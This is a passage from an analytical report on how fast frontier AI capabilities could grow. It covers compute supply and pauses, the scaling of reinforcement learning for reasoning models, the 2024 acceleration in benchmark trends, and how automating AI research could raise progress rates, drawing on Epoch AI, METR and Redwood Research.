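Algorithmic efficiency may not catch up fully, because it depends on research done along the way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a field in which total compute doubles every six months and developers divide it between customers, capability research and safety research. The pace of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute in capability research, multiplied by a productivity term that rises with capability. If capability research stopped for six months in this model, progress would resume 1.4 times as fast as before,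 because compute would have doubled. Without the pause, progress would have been even faster by then, because the research would have produced more capable AI, so the field would not make up the lost progress.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on how long it lasts and what it covers. If only large training runs stop, experiments can continue, so better methods can accumulate along with the chips. A long pause could slow chip purchases, since Epoch AI expects investors to wait for the returns from one generation of models before paying for a much larger one. A short pause has little effect on hardware that companies ordered a year or two earlier.

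The two-week pause was too short to delay much progress. At 5x a year, training compute grows about 6% in two weeks, and the ECI usually rises by about half a point. The later, broader pause could have delayed more, but a catch-up would still be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases. In early November, Epoch AI still reported ECI growth of 14 points a year, although a few unusual weeks would barely change a trend fitted over two years.

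### How much faster could supply grow?

Most of these triggers reallocate existing chips. A lasting acceleration would require the chip supply to grow faster, and its growth has slowed since 2023. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT's success led to a rush to buy Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

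Individual suppliers can still grow very quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. The third-quarter shipments equal about a third of the total computing power the five laboratories had at the end of 2025. A laboratory with first claim on a surge like this could grow its computing power much faster than the industry average.

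Adding hardware takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, two years to upgrade a chip factory significantly and four to five years to build a new one. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Some projects are faster. xAI completed the original Colossus cluster in 122 days, and Epoch AI suggests that an "AI Manhattan Project" could also shorten these times. But companies must generally order or start building the hardware for a surge well in advance, so outsiders have a better chance of predicting a hardware surge than a software breakthrough.

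Electricity looks like less of a constraint over the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that US power supply will likely expand enough to support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also estimates that chip production could allow runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, ten times what current growth requires. If developers used that tenfold margin evenly over four years, training compute would grow about 9x a year and effective compute about 27x, which is only 1.2 times the baseline rate.

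Memory matters particularly for serving models, because each answer requires moving large amounts of data. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity covers memory and connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x. Better memory and connections could therefore free some chips for training, but only if demand for inference, which has been growing even faster than this capacity, slowed down.

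Money is a tighter constraint. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on reserves or raise outside money to keep expanding at the same pace. The leading laboratories have more room. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing 3x a year. Their fast revenue growth helps pay for this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August.

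These two laboratories can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20% and grow their compute 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, so their share reaches about 80% within five years. If their share somehow rose that much in one year, their compute would grow 12x. With software at 3x, effective compute would grow 36x, which is only 1.3 times the baseline rate.

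Once this room runs out, growth will tend to slow. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining growth of 4x a year at the leading laboratories would then require total investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

### What a change in compute growth does to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the connection between compute growth and METR's time horizon. They start from two equations:

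time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find faster as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Training and experiment compute usually grow together, so the model gives:

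growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The remaining term, s, is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. If s is constant, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check this, the researchers compared differently sized models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay roughly the same. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The estimate of s was 0.454. The evidence is modest because it comes from only two families and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. The returns also seemed to diminish slightly at the top.

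They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. In the model, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon is delayed by seven years. If returns diminish, as some evidence in the data suggests, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

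The same formula works for an acceleration. If the growth rate of compute doubled permanently, the horizon's doubling time would eventually fall from seven months to three and a half. Larger training runs would take effect first, and better algorithms would follow over some months as the additional experiments produced results. A single 5x increase in training compute would roughly double the horizon. If the laboratory took that compute from experiments and kept the new split, slower research would eventually reduce the 5x gain to about 3x (using the λ/β of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI).

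The model's main weakness is that it treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms. This rules out by assumption an acceleration driven by AI researchers, as the paper acknowledges. Including human researchers changes the slowdown result only a little. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The paper assumes that compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates up to 2025, but capability growth sped up during 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A surge in hardware does not seem to have caused this speedup, the clearest recent one. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's trend for frontier training compute has stayed at 5x a year since 2020.

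## Could a new training method cause a burst of progress?

A new training method is the most likely cause of the 2024 acceleration. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer, and the best benchmark scores began to rise about twice as fast. Researchers disagree about whether the faster rate will last.

### What a discovery changes

Most improvements to training methods are small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested a range of changes and found that most gave a gain of less than 2x individually. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave small models a combined gain of 7.9x rather than the 21.7x expected from multiplying the separate gains. A steady supply of such small improvements produces steady growth.

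A discovery can raise effective compute in two ways. It can make existing training compute much more effective, which is a one-off gain. It can also give developers a new use for compute that at first brings larger improvements than more of the old kind of training would. Growth then stays above trend while developers are moving compute into the new use.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the main historical example of a one-off gain. The same researchers estimate that it was worth about 77x at that year's training budgets. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about 60x, which is about four years of algorithmic progress at the average rate they measured. If a 77x gain had taken full effect within a single year, effective compute would have grown about 1,150x that year on the 15x baseline, or 2.6 times the usual rate in orders of magnitude.

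The historical estimates cannot show whether anything so abrupt happened, because Ho and colleagues fitted a constant exponential trend to the whole period from 2012 to 2023, which spreads any jump over many years. The transformer's advantage was also much smaller in experiments that used little compute, so researchers could see its full size only in large training runs. The extrapolated gain grew from an initial 77x to 352x at the amounts of compute used in 2023. That growth works out to about 1.3x a year after 2017, which is modest compared with the initial gain.

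Discoveries large enough to break the trend seem to be rare. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lists perhaps two in about 20 years: deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image classifier AlexNet, and, less certainly, large-scale generative pre-training, starting with GPT-1. As a crude base rate, this suggests a 10% chance in any given year. The post also argues that even steady progress needs a constant supply of promising new methods. If so, many discoveries only keep growth on trend.

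### Reasoning models

Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts with a pre-trained model. Developers give it difficult problems, check its solutions and adjust it so that successful reasoning becomes more likely. The model also learns to use much longer reasoning, so developers can improve its answers further by letting it work longer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pre-training compute would have produced the same gains as reasoning training. It fits a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, would have needed to match the reasoning model o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the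 estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value around 10x. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Epoch AI suggested that this was plausibly a bigger gain than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. The more recent estimate of 77x for the transformer makes that doubtful. The 10x figure also includes the benefit of longer answers. Comparing versions of Anthropic's Claude, Epoch AI attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to extra computation at run time. Splitting 10x evenly would mean about 3x from each, since the two gains multiply, and the extra run-time computation has to be repeated for every answer.

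Rivals copied the method quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Such fast adoption makes a discovery more likely to show up as a burst of progress across the whole frontier.

### The acceleration of 2024

To look for a break in the trend, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and scored 149 models released up to December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI's headline figure is a 90% acceleration.

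The speed-up estimate is very uncertain because there are only seventeen data points, and some of the scores from before 2023 are very imprecise. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the lines, and got a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x for the speed-up. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra parameters.

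METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI found that the horizon's growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using scores downloaded on 1 September 2026. The current trend of 14 points a year comes from the reasoning models. For other models, the record rose by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, based on 10 record-setting models. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the comparison cannot show how fast models without reasoning training would have improved since then.

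April 2024 seems too early for the break if reasoning models caused the acceleration, because OpenAI did not release the first ones until 12 September. Even Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break, which runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before then. The likely explanation is that the method fits two lines that must meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. In the September data, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models. If the two lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A method that allows no jump would therefore tend to place the break too early.

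Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under those limits.

Still, the benefits extend beyond mathematics and programming. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across its collection of benchmarks, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken, but it helped on a test of open-ended answers. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to score, so this comparison probably overstates how broad the gains are.

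### Scaling up from a low base

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because they had spent so little on it. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the reinforcement-learning stage of R1, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training a model. Ege Erdil, who made the estimate, predicted an acceleration in 2025 partly because of this gap.

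Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, or 1,000x a year, while pre-training grows 5x a year. After t years the two are equal when:

0.01 × 1,000^t = 5^t

This gives t = ln 100 / ln 200 ≈ 0.87 years, or about ten months. The table shows how total training compute would grow if both rates continued. All amounts are multiples of pre-training compute at the start.

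| Months | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth in total over four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8x |
| 8 | 2.9 | 1 | 3.9 | 2.2x |
| 12 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 3.8x |
| 16 | 8.5 | 100 | 109 | 7.2x |

At first, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to total training compute, which grows 1.8x in the first four months, compared with 1.7x from pre-training alone. In the last four months in the table, the total would have to grow 7.2x, more than it normally grows in a year. No laboratory could keep that up for long. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, it can only grow about as fast as the budget, at around 5x a year.

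The starting share makes little difference to the timing. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would delay the point of equality by about five months.

OpenAI's published charts suggest that scores rise by a similar amount each time reinforcement-learning compute grows tenfold. Growth of 1,000x a year amounts to three tenfold increases, while growth of 5x amounts to only 0.7. If growth slowed from 1,000x to 5x a year, capability gains from this source would therefore fall to less than a quarter of their previous pace, even though spending on it was still rising.

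Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) applied this argument to actual models. OpenAI had indicated that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI took this to mean compute for reasoning training only. It had no absolute figure for either model, so it looked at other models. R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as its pre-training. The ratio was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both had learned from the outputs of other reasoning models, so they are weaker evidence about frontier models.

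Epoch AI concluded that the compute used for reasoning training could catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. It would then grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated at about 4x a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well. A shortage of suitable problems or the cost of the necessary experiments could cause the slowdown sooner. But Epoch AI also said that better data and algorithms might have driven most of the gains, in which case fast progress could continue after growth in compute slows.

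At least one company may have reached that point on schedule. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but Epoch AI's notes on the model give a range of 10% to 100% of pre-training compute. For GPT-5, OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

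So far, the slowdown has not appeared in the ECI. The record rose 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The argument that the gains are temporary

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) was worthwhile only because it started with so little compute. If RL grew tenfold from o1 to o3, from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training, total training compute rose by only about 10%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

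Ord also argues that reinforcement learning turns compute into capability very inefficiently. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord infers that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as run-time computation does for the same improvement. Combining this with estimates of how run-time computation compares with training, he calculates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as 100 times more pre-training, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next.

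Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far from spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Another tenfold increase might bring one more jump, but he expected that to be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

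Ord's exchange rate is very rough. It relies on a few company charts, mostly of results on one mathematics competition, and the o1 chart has no numbers on its compute axis. It also assumes that the method stays the same, but developers are looking for better problems and more efficient ways for models to learn from them.

Even if Ord's exchange rate is right, growth could stay above its old rate after the rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning ends. On his figures, 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning is worth 10 times as much pre-training. Combined with the 15x baseline, that gives growth of 150x a year during the scale-up, which is 1.85 times the baseline rate on a log scale. This exactly matches the acceleration in the ECI, probably by luck. Once reinforcement learning slowed to 5x a year, it would contribute only 1.7x a year, and effective compute would grow about 26x a year,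 or 1.2 times the baseline rate. Most of the acceleration would disappear, but the rest would last as long as developers kept increasing both kinds of training.

The strongest evidence against a quick fade is that the faster ECI trend had lasted about two years by September 2026. If reinforcement learning had started at 1% of pre-training compute when o1-preview came out, the scale-up in the example would have ended in July 2025. But the record kept rising at the same pace for at least ten months after that.

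Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning. If the starting share was 0.01%, the scale-up would have ended in about June 2026, too late to have much effect on the available scores. Other sources of progress may also have taken over, including larger pre-training runs and more computation per answer, which Ord expected to continue. AI tools may also have been speeding up the research itself from late 2025. But the trend is evidence against the simpler claim that the acceleration came only from scaling up reinforcement learning while it took little compute, and that this opportunity ran out in 2025.

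In a post, Redwood Research says that reasoning models probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than trend, without causing a massive break like the two earlier ones.

### Telling a used-up method from a lasting change

The most useful evidence would be a breakdown of training compute by stage. If scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base caused the acceleration, growth should slow soon after its share of the total stops rising. That explanation would be hard to defend if growth were still as fast a year later. Laboratories keep this breakdown confidential, so outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence.

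One of these is how much better a new model is than its predecessor at the same number of tokens. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance, and that o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on two benchmarks. If that ratio shrank towards one in later generations while the best scores kept rising, the remaining progress would come from longer and more expensive answers. A steady ratio would suggest that training was still improving the models, although the improvement might come from pre-training.

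Performance on tasks that are hard to check would also be useful evidence. If scores in creative writing began to rise as quickly as scores in mathematics, developers would probably have found a way to extend reinforcement learning to new areas, leaving them many more problems to train on. If the gains stayed concentrated in mathematics and programming, developers could run out of useful problems sooner.

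None of this would reveal a slowdown immediately. Suppose ECI growth had fallen from 14 points a year back to 6 on 9 June 2026, the date of the last record in Epoch AI's September data. A model exactly on the slower trend would have stayed inside Epoch AI's 90% band for the next record for a little over five months, until mid-November. No model released between 9 June and mid-August set a new record, but two months is too short a gap to indicate a slowdown. If faster growth returned after a longer lull, it could mean either that reinforcement learning still had room to improve or that researchers had found another method to replace it.

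## How would AI that does AI research raise the rate of progress?

AI that took over part of AI research could speed up the search for better methods, which would in turn make AI better at research. Automating some research tasks lets people do the rest faster. Research effort combines their work with the chips they use for experiments, and more research effort makes algorithmic efficiency grow faster. Much of the gain from automation doesn't carry through to effective compute growth, because AI does only some of the tasks, labour is only one input to research, and software is only one source of that growth.

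### The tasks in AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop where researchers from frontier companies, government and universities discussed automating AI research. It divides the research work at these companies between two main jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep long runs from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets and training environments. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power.

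The report also ranks the tasks from engineering, the lowest, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting a research strategy, the highest. Higher-ranked tasks take longer and need more context and experience. Benchmarks already existed for engineering and for conducting experiments, but the workshop's organisers knew of none for ideas or strategy.

AI started with the most basic tasks in AI research. One participant had used internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. Another said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Companies also use language models to filter training data and grade answers in quantities too large for people to read.

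*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most where checking a result takes little time or compute. For example, a computer can test in minutes whether a program makes a model run faster. A new network design is harder to judge because its advantage may appear only in large training runs, as the transformer's did.

Time horizons are a poor guide to how much of this work AI has taken over. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. To estimate the speed-up, METR would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand.

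### The work that AI leaves to people

Suppose AI does a share s of the work g times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

labour uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

If AI makes half the work instantaneous, researchers are at most 2x faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If it makes 90% of the work instantaneous, they are at most 10x faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Doing half the work ten times as fast already gives an uplift of 1.8x out of a possible 2x, so once AI is fairly fast, extending it to more of the work matters much more than speeding it up further.

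Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, asked around about how much of a researcher's time coding took before AI, and the typical answer was about half. If that is right, even instant coding would at most double researchers' speed.

This limit assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Researchers may be able to substitute one for the other, for example by coding and running five versions of an experiment instead of working out which one is best. Kwa also considers a formula in which each doubling of code output raises research output by the same percentage. Under that formula, if researchers spend half their time coding, 100x as much code would make them 10x as productive, and their productivity would have no hard cap.

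Some evidence weighs against the strict version. If the proportions were fixed and coding took half of researchers' time, they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Yet Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Either the proportions are flexible or, as Kwa thinks is possible, much of the new code is wordy or barely useful.

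New kinds of work may also appear. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie" model, in which researchers keep finding that further progress requires contributions AI cannot yet make. AI could then do 90% of today's tasks while people spent most of their time on new ones.

A similar limit applies to the algorithms themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a training process with two necessary parts, where AI helps to improve only one:

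1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If both parts use the same amount of compute at first and AI cuts the second part's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stalls until something improves the first part too. Doubling efficiency equals about three months of growth on the 15x baseline. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, if the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic already use a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that. The paper calls such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

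### From faster researchers to faster progress

Some measures of productivity exaggerate the gain from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking how many times faster all of a company's staff would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. A 4x uplift in this sense is as useful as doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It is harder to reach than a 4x speed-up on the tasks people do with AI, because those include low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Making employees ten times as fast is also worth much more than hiring ten times as many.

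If researchers worked ten times as fast and had ten times as much experiment compute, software progress would initially be ten times as fast. AI that speeds up only the researchers supplies one of these two inputs. The simplest formula weights them equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

With the same chips, a 10x labour uplift therefore makes software progress about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. The researchers can prepare ten times as many experiments but cannot run them all, so they benefit mainly from choosing and designing experiments better.

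The table applies this formula to the 15x baseline, with growth in training compute unchanged. It uses the highest uplift that each degree of automation allows if the remaining work is a strict bottleneck.

| Share of work AI makes instantaneous | Labour uplift | Software progress compared with before | Effective compute growth | Overall rate compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.4 times | 24x a year | 1.2 times |
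| 75% | 4x | 2 times | 45x a year | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10x | 3.2 times | 161x a year | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 100x | 10 times | 295,000x a year | 4.7 times |

Doubling the overall rate would require a labour uplift of about 12x, which means AI would have to remove about 92% of the work. The bottom row deserves little trust, because Redwood Research expects a similar formula to hold only for increases of less than about 30x, and *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which progress approaches a maximum speed if labour grows while compute stays fixed.

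Other estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress range from about 5x to 40x. Redwood Research estimates that 5.3x would be enough. It gives labour slightly more weight than compute, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, and attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms, compared with about 40% in the 15x baseline. Redwood also says the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* would require about 8x. Anthropic has said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which implies about 40x if it meant the 4x figure from its staff survey. Redwood is very sceptical of that.

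Nobody has measured the weights well. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. In that range, a 10x labour uplift would make software progress 2 to 5 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests inferring the weights from budgets, since a company that spends its money well will spend more on the inputs that help more. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour exponent of one-third, doubling the overall rate on the 15x baseline would take a labour uplift of about 42x. Anthropic's statement implies a figure close to that, but the cost of training models is only a rough guide to a research budget.

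All these figures describe the speed-up when the uplift first arrives. Laboratories have been increasing their staff and chips roughly 2x to 3x a year, yet efficiency has grown at a fairly steady rate, presumably because improvements get harder to find. How long the faster rate would last depends on how quickly they get harder to find. According to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, automation would speed up progress even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself. Once AI does the research, growth in computing power also increases the number and quality of the researchers.

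Estimates for full automation are much higher. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the initial speed-up in software progress at 2x to 32x compared with 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8x. On the 15x baseline, effective compute would grow about 33,000x a year at the median speed-up. METR's definition of an acceleration requires about 3,400x a year for two years, so the median estimate would meet it only if the faster rate lasted for most of that time. At the low end of the range, the overall rate would less than double.

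### The dispute over abrupt and continuous change

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the explosion might not happen, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, asked how much more intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He expected these returns to be high enough for very rapid growth. One of his examples is the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans, which seems to have produced a sudden leap in ability. *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* also mentions this example.

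Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that change would be continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to speed up their work. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He did not think the chimpanzee comparison contradicted this, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies deliberately train for useful skills.

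Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) quantifies the disagreement in terms of the effective compute gap between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. If the gap is 10x, growth of 15x a year would close it in about ten months. If it is 10,000x, the same growth would take three years and five months, or less if AI sped up research along the way. A small gap would make the transition abrupt even if capabilities improved at a steady rate.

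### The case for a gradual rise

*How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call a rough research note, gives two reasons to expect a gradual change: AI will take over research tasks a few at a time, and better methods take time to produce better AI. They define the transition as starting when 1% more AI labour would speed up progress more than a tenth as much as 1% more human labour, and ending when that fraction exceeds nine-tenths. They think the transition could take from months to decades.

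Partial automation spreads the gains over time. Suppose AI makes another 10% of the original work instantaneous every quarter. The maximum labour uplift is only 1.25x after two quarters and 2x after five, but it doubles from 5x to 10x between the eighth and ninth quarters. Under the square-root formula, even that doubling raises the overall growth rate only from 1.5 to 1.9 times the baseline.

Ordinary progress between models is also fairly smooth. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that ten times as much effective compute would let a company run three times as many copies of an AI worker, each 1.25 times as fast. Each copy would also do better work, improving from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human engineer to the 50th-best. A company that released several models while its effective compute grew tenfold would spread those gains over several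 smaller steps.

Time lags are longer for hardware than for software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months, while post-training improvements take much less time. New chip designs take many months to reach factories and be produced in volume, and building new factories takes even longer. They therefore expect AI to speed up software first, then chip technology and finally chip production. In interviews they cite, chip experts guessed that hardware progress could become 2 to 4 times as fast within a year if AI designed chips 100 times as fast as people do.

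A model also has to be in use before it can speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents this with a single delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity. The delay includes the time a laboratory needs to train, evaluate and deploy the new system, and it slows each turn of the feedback loop. A delay of three to six months would rule out an overnight jump in effective compute, but it would still allow several turns within two or three years, so a short-run acceleration would remain possible.

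### The case for a jump

Removing the last bottleneck could have a much larger effect than removing an earlier one. Suppose AI does 90% of the work 30 times as fast as people. The labour uplift is then 7.7x, because people still need their usual time for the last 10%. If a new model gains the one skill needed to do that part just as fast, the uplift rises to 30x. On the square-root formula, effective compute growth then jumps from about 105x a year to about 2,000x, which raises the overall rate of progress from 1.7 to 2.8 times the baseline.

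This would happen only if a model learned to do the last task all at once. A model might instead learn to choose good experiments in familiar areas first, while people continued to make the difficult choices for another year. The "expanding pie" would soften the jump further. But if the remaining skills, such as choosing a research direction and recognising when it has failed, depend on one another, a model might acquire them at about the same time.

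Progress could also jump because AI researchers can be copied. A company needs months or years to recruit and train people, and staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown about 2x to 3x a year. Once a company has trained a model, however, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Davidson and colleagues write that a few hundred people at each laboratory work on software research, and that automation could quickly raise this to the equivalent of millions. With roughly 10,000 times as much labour, the square-root formula would predict progress 100 times as fast. But the estimates they report for the initial speed-up range from 2x to 20x. Many copies working in parallel are less useful than a few very fast researchers, and experiments and training runs still take time.

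A new model can change how a laboratory works within a quarter. Kwa reports that code output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its earlier level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when staff probably gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Research output cannot have risen as sharply if coding is only half the job, but the rise in code output shows that laboratories can adopt new models much faster than the wider economy does.

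Laboratories could also run more AI researchers by redirecting chips from other uses. If a company ran its AI researchers on 1% of its compute and served customers with 50%, moving the customers' share to the AI researchers would let it run 51 times as many copies. It would lose most of its revenue, so it would probably do this only if it expected an enormous advantage. Smaller shifts are already under way. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so even after this growth it could be only a small part of research effort.

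Outsiders might get little warning of a jump. Toner and colleagues caution that there may be little evidence about whether AI can handle ideas and strategy, the hardest tasks to automate, until shortly before it can do all of AI research. They suggest watching how long AI takes to move from one level of the ladder to the next. However, the workshop's participants could reconcile the same evidence with opposite expectations. Some saw the tasks AI still failed at as lasting bottlenecks, while others expected better tools to remove those bottlenecks and cause another burst of progress.

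## Once progress speeds up, would it fade, hold or keep accelerating?

Extra research effort speeds up algorithmic progress immediately, but the effect fades as further improvements get harder to find. Progress stays fast only if research effort keeps growing faster than it used to. AI could make that happen, since better algorithms allow more and better AI researchers. The available estimates suggest that this feedback is too weak to sustain itself today but may become strong enough once AI can do all of the research.

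### The growth law

Most models of this question borrow a law that economists use to describe innovation:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
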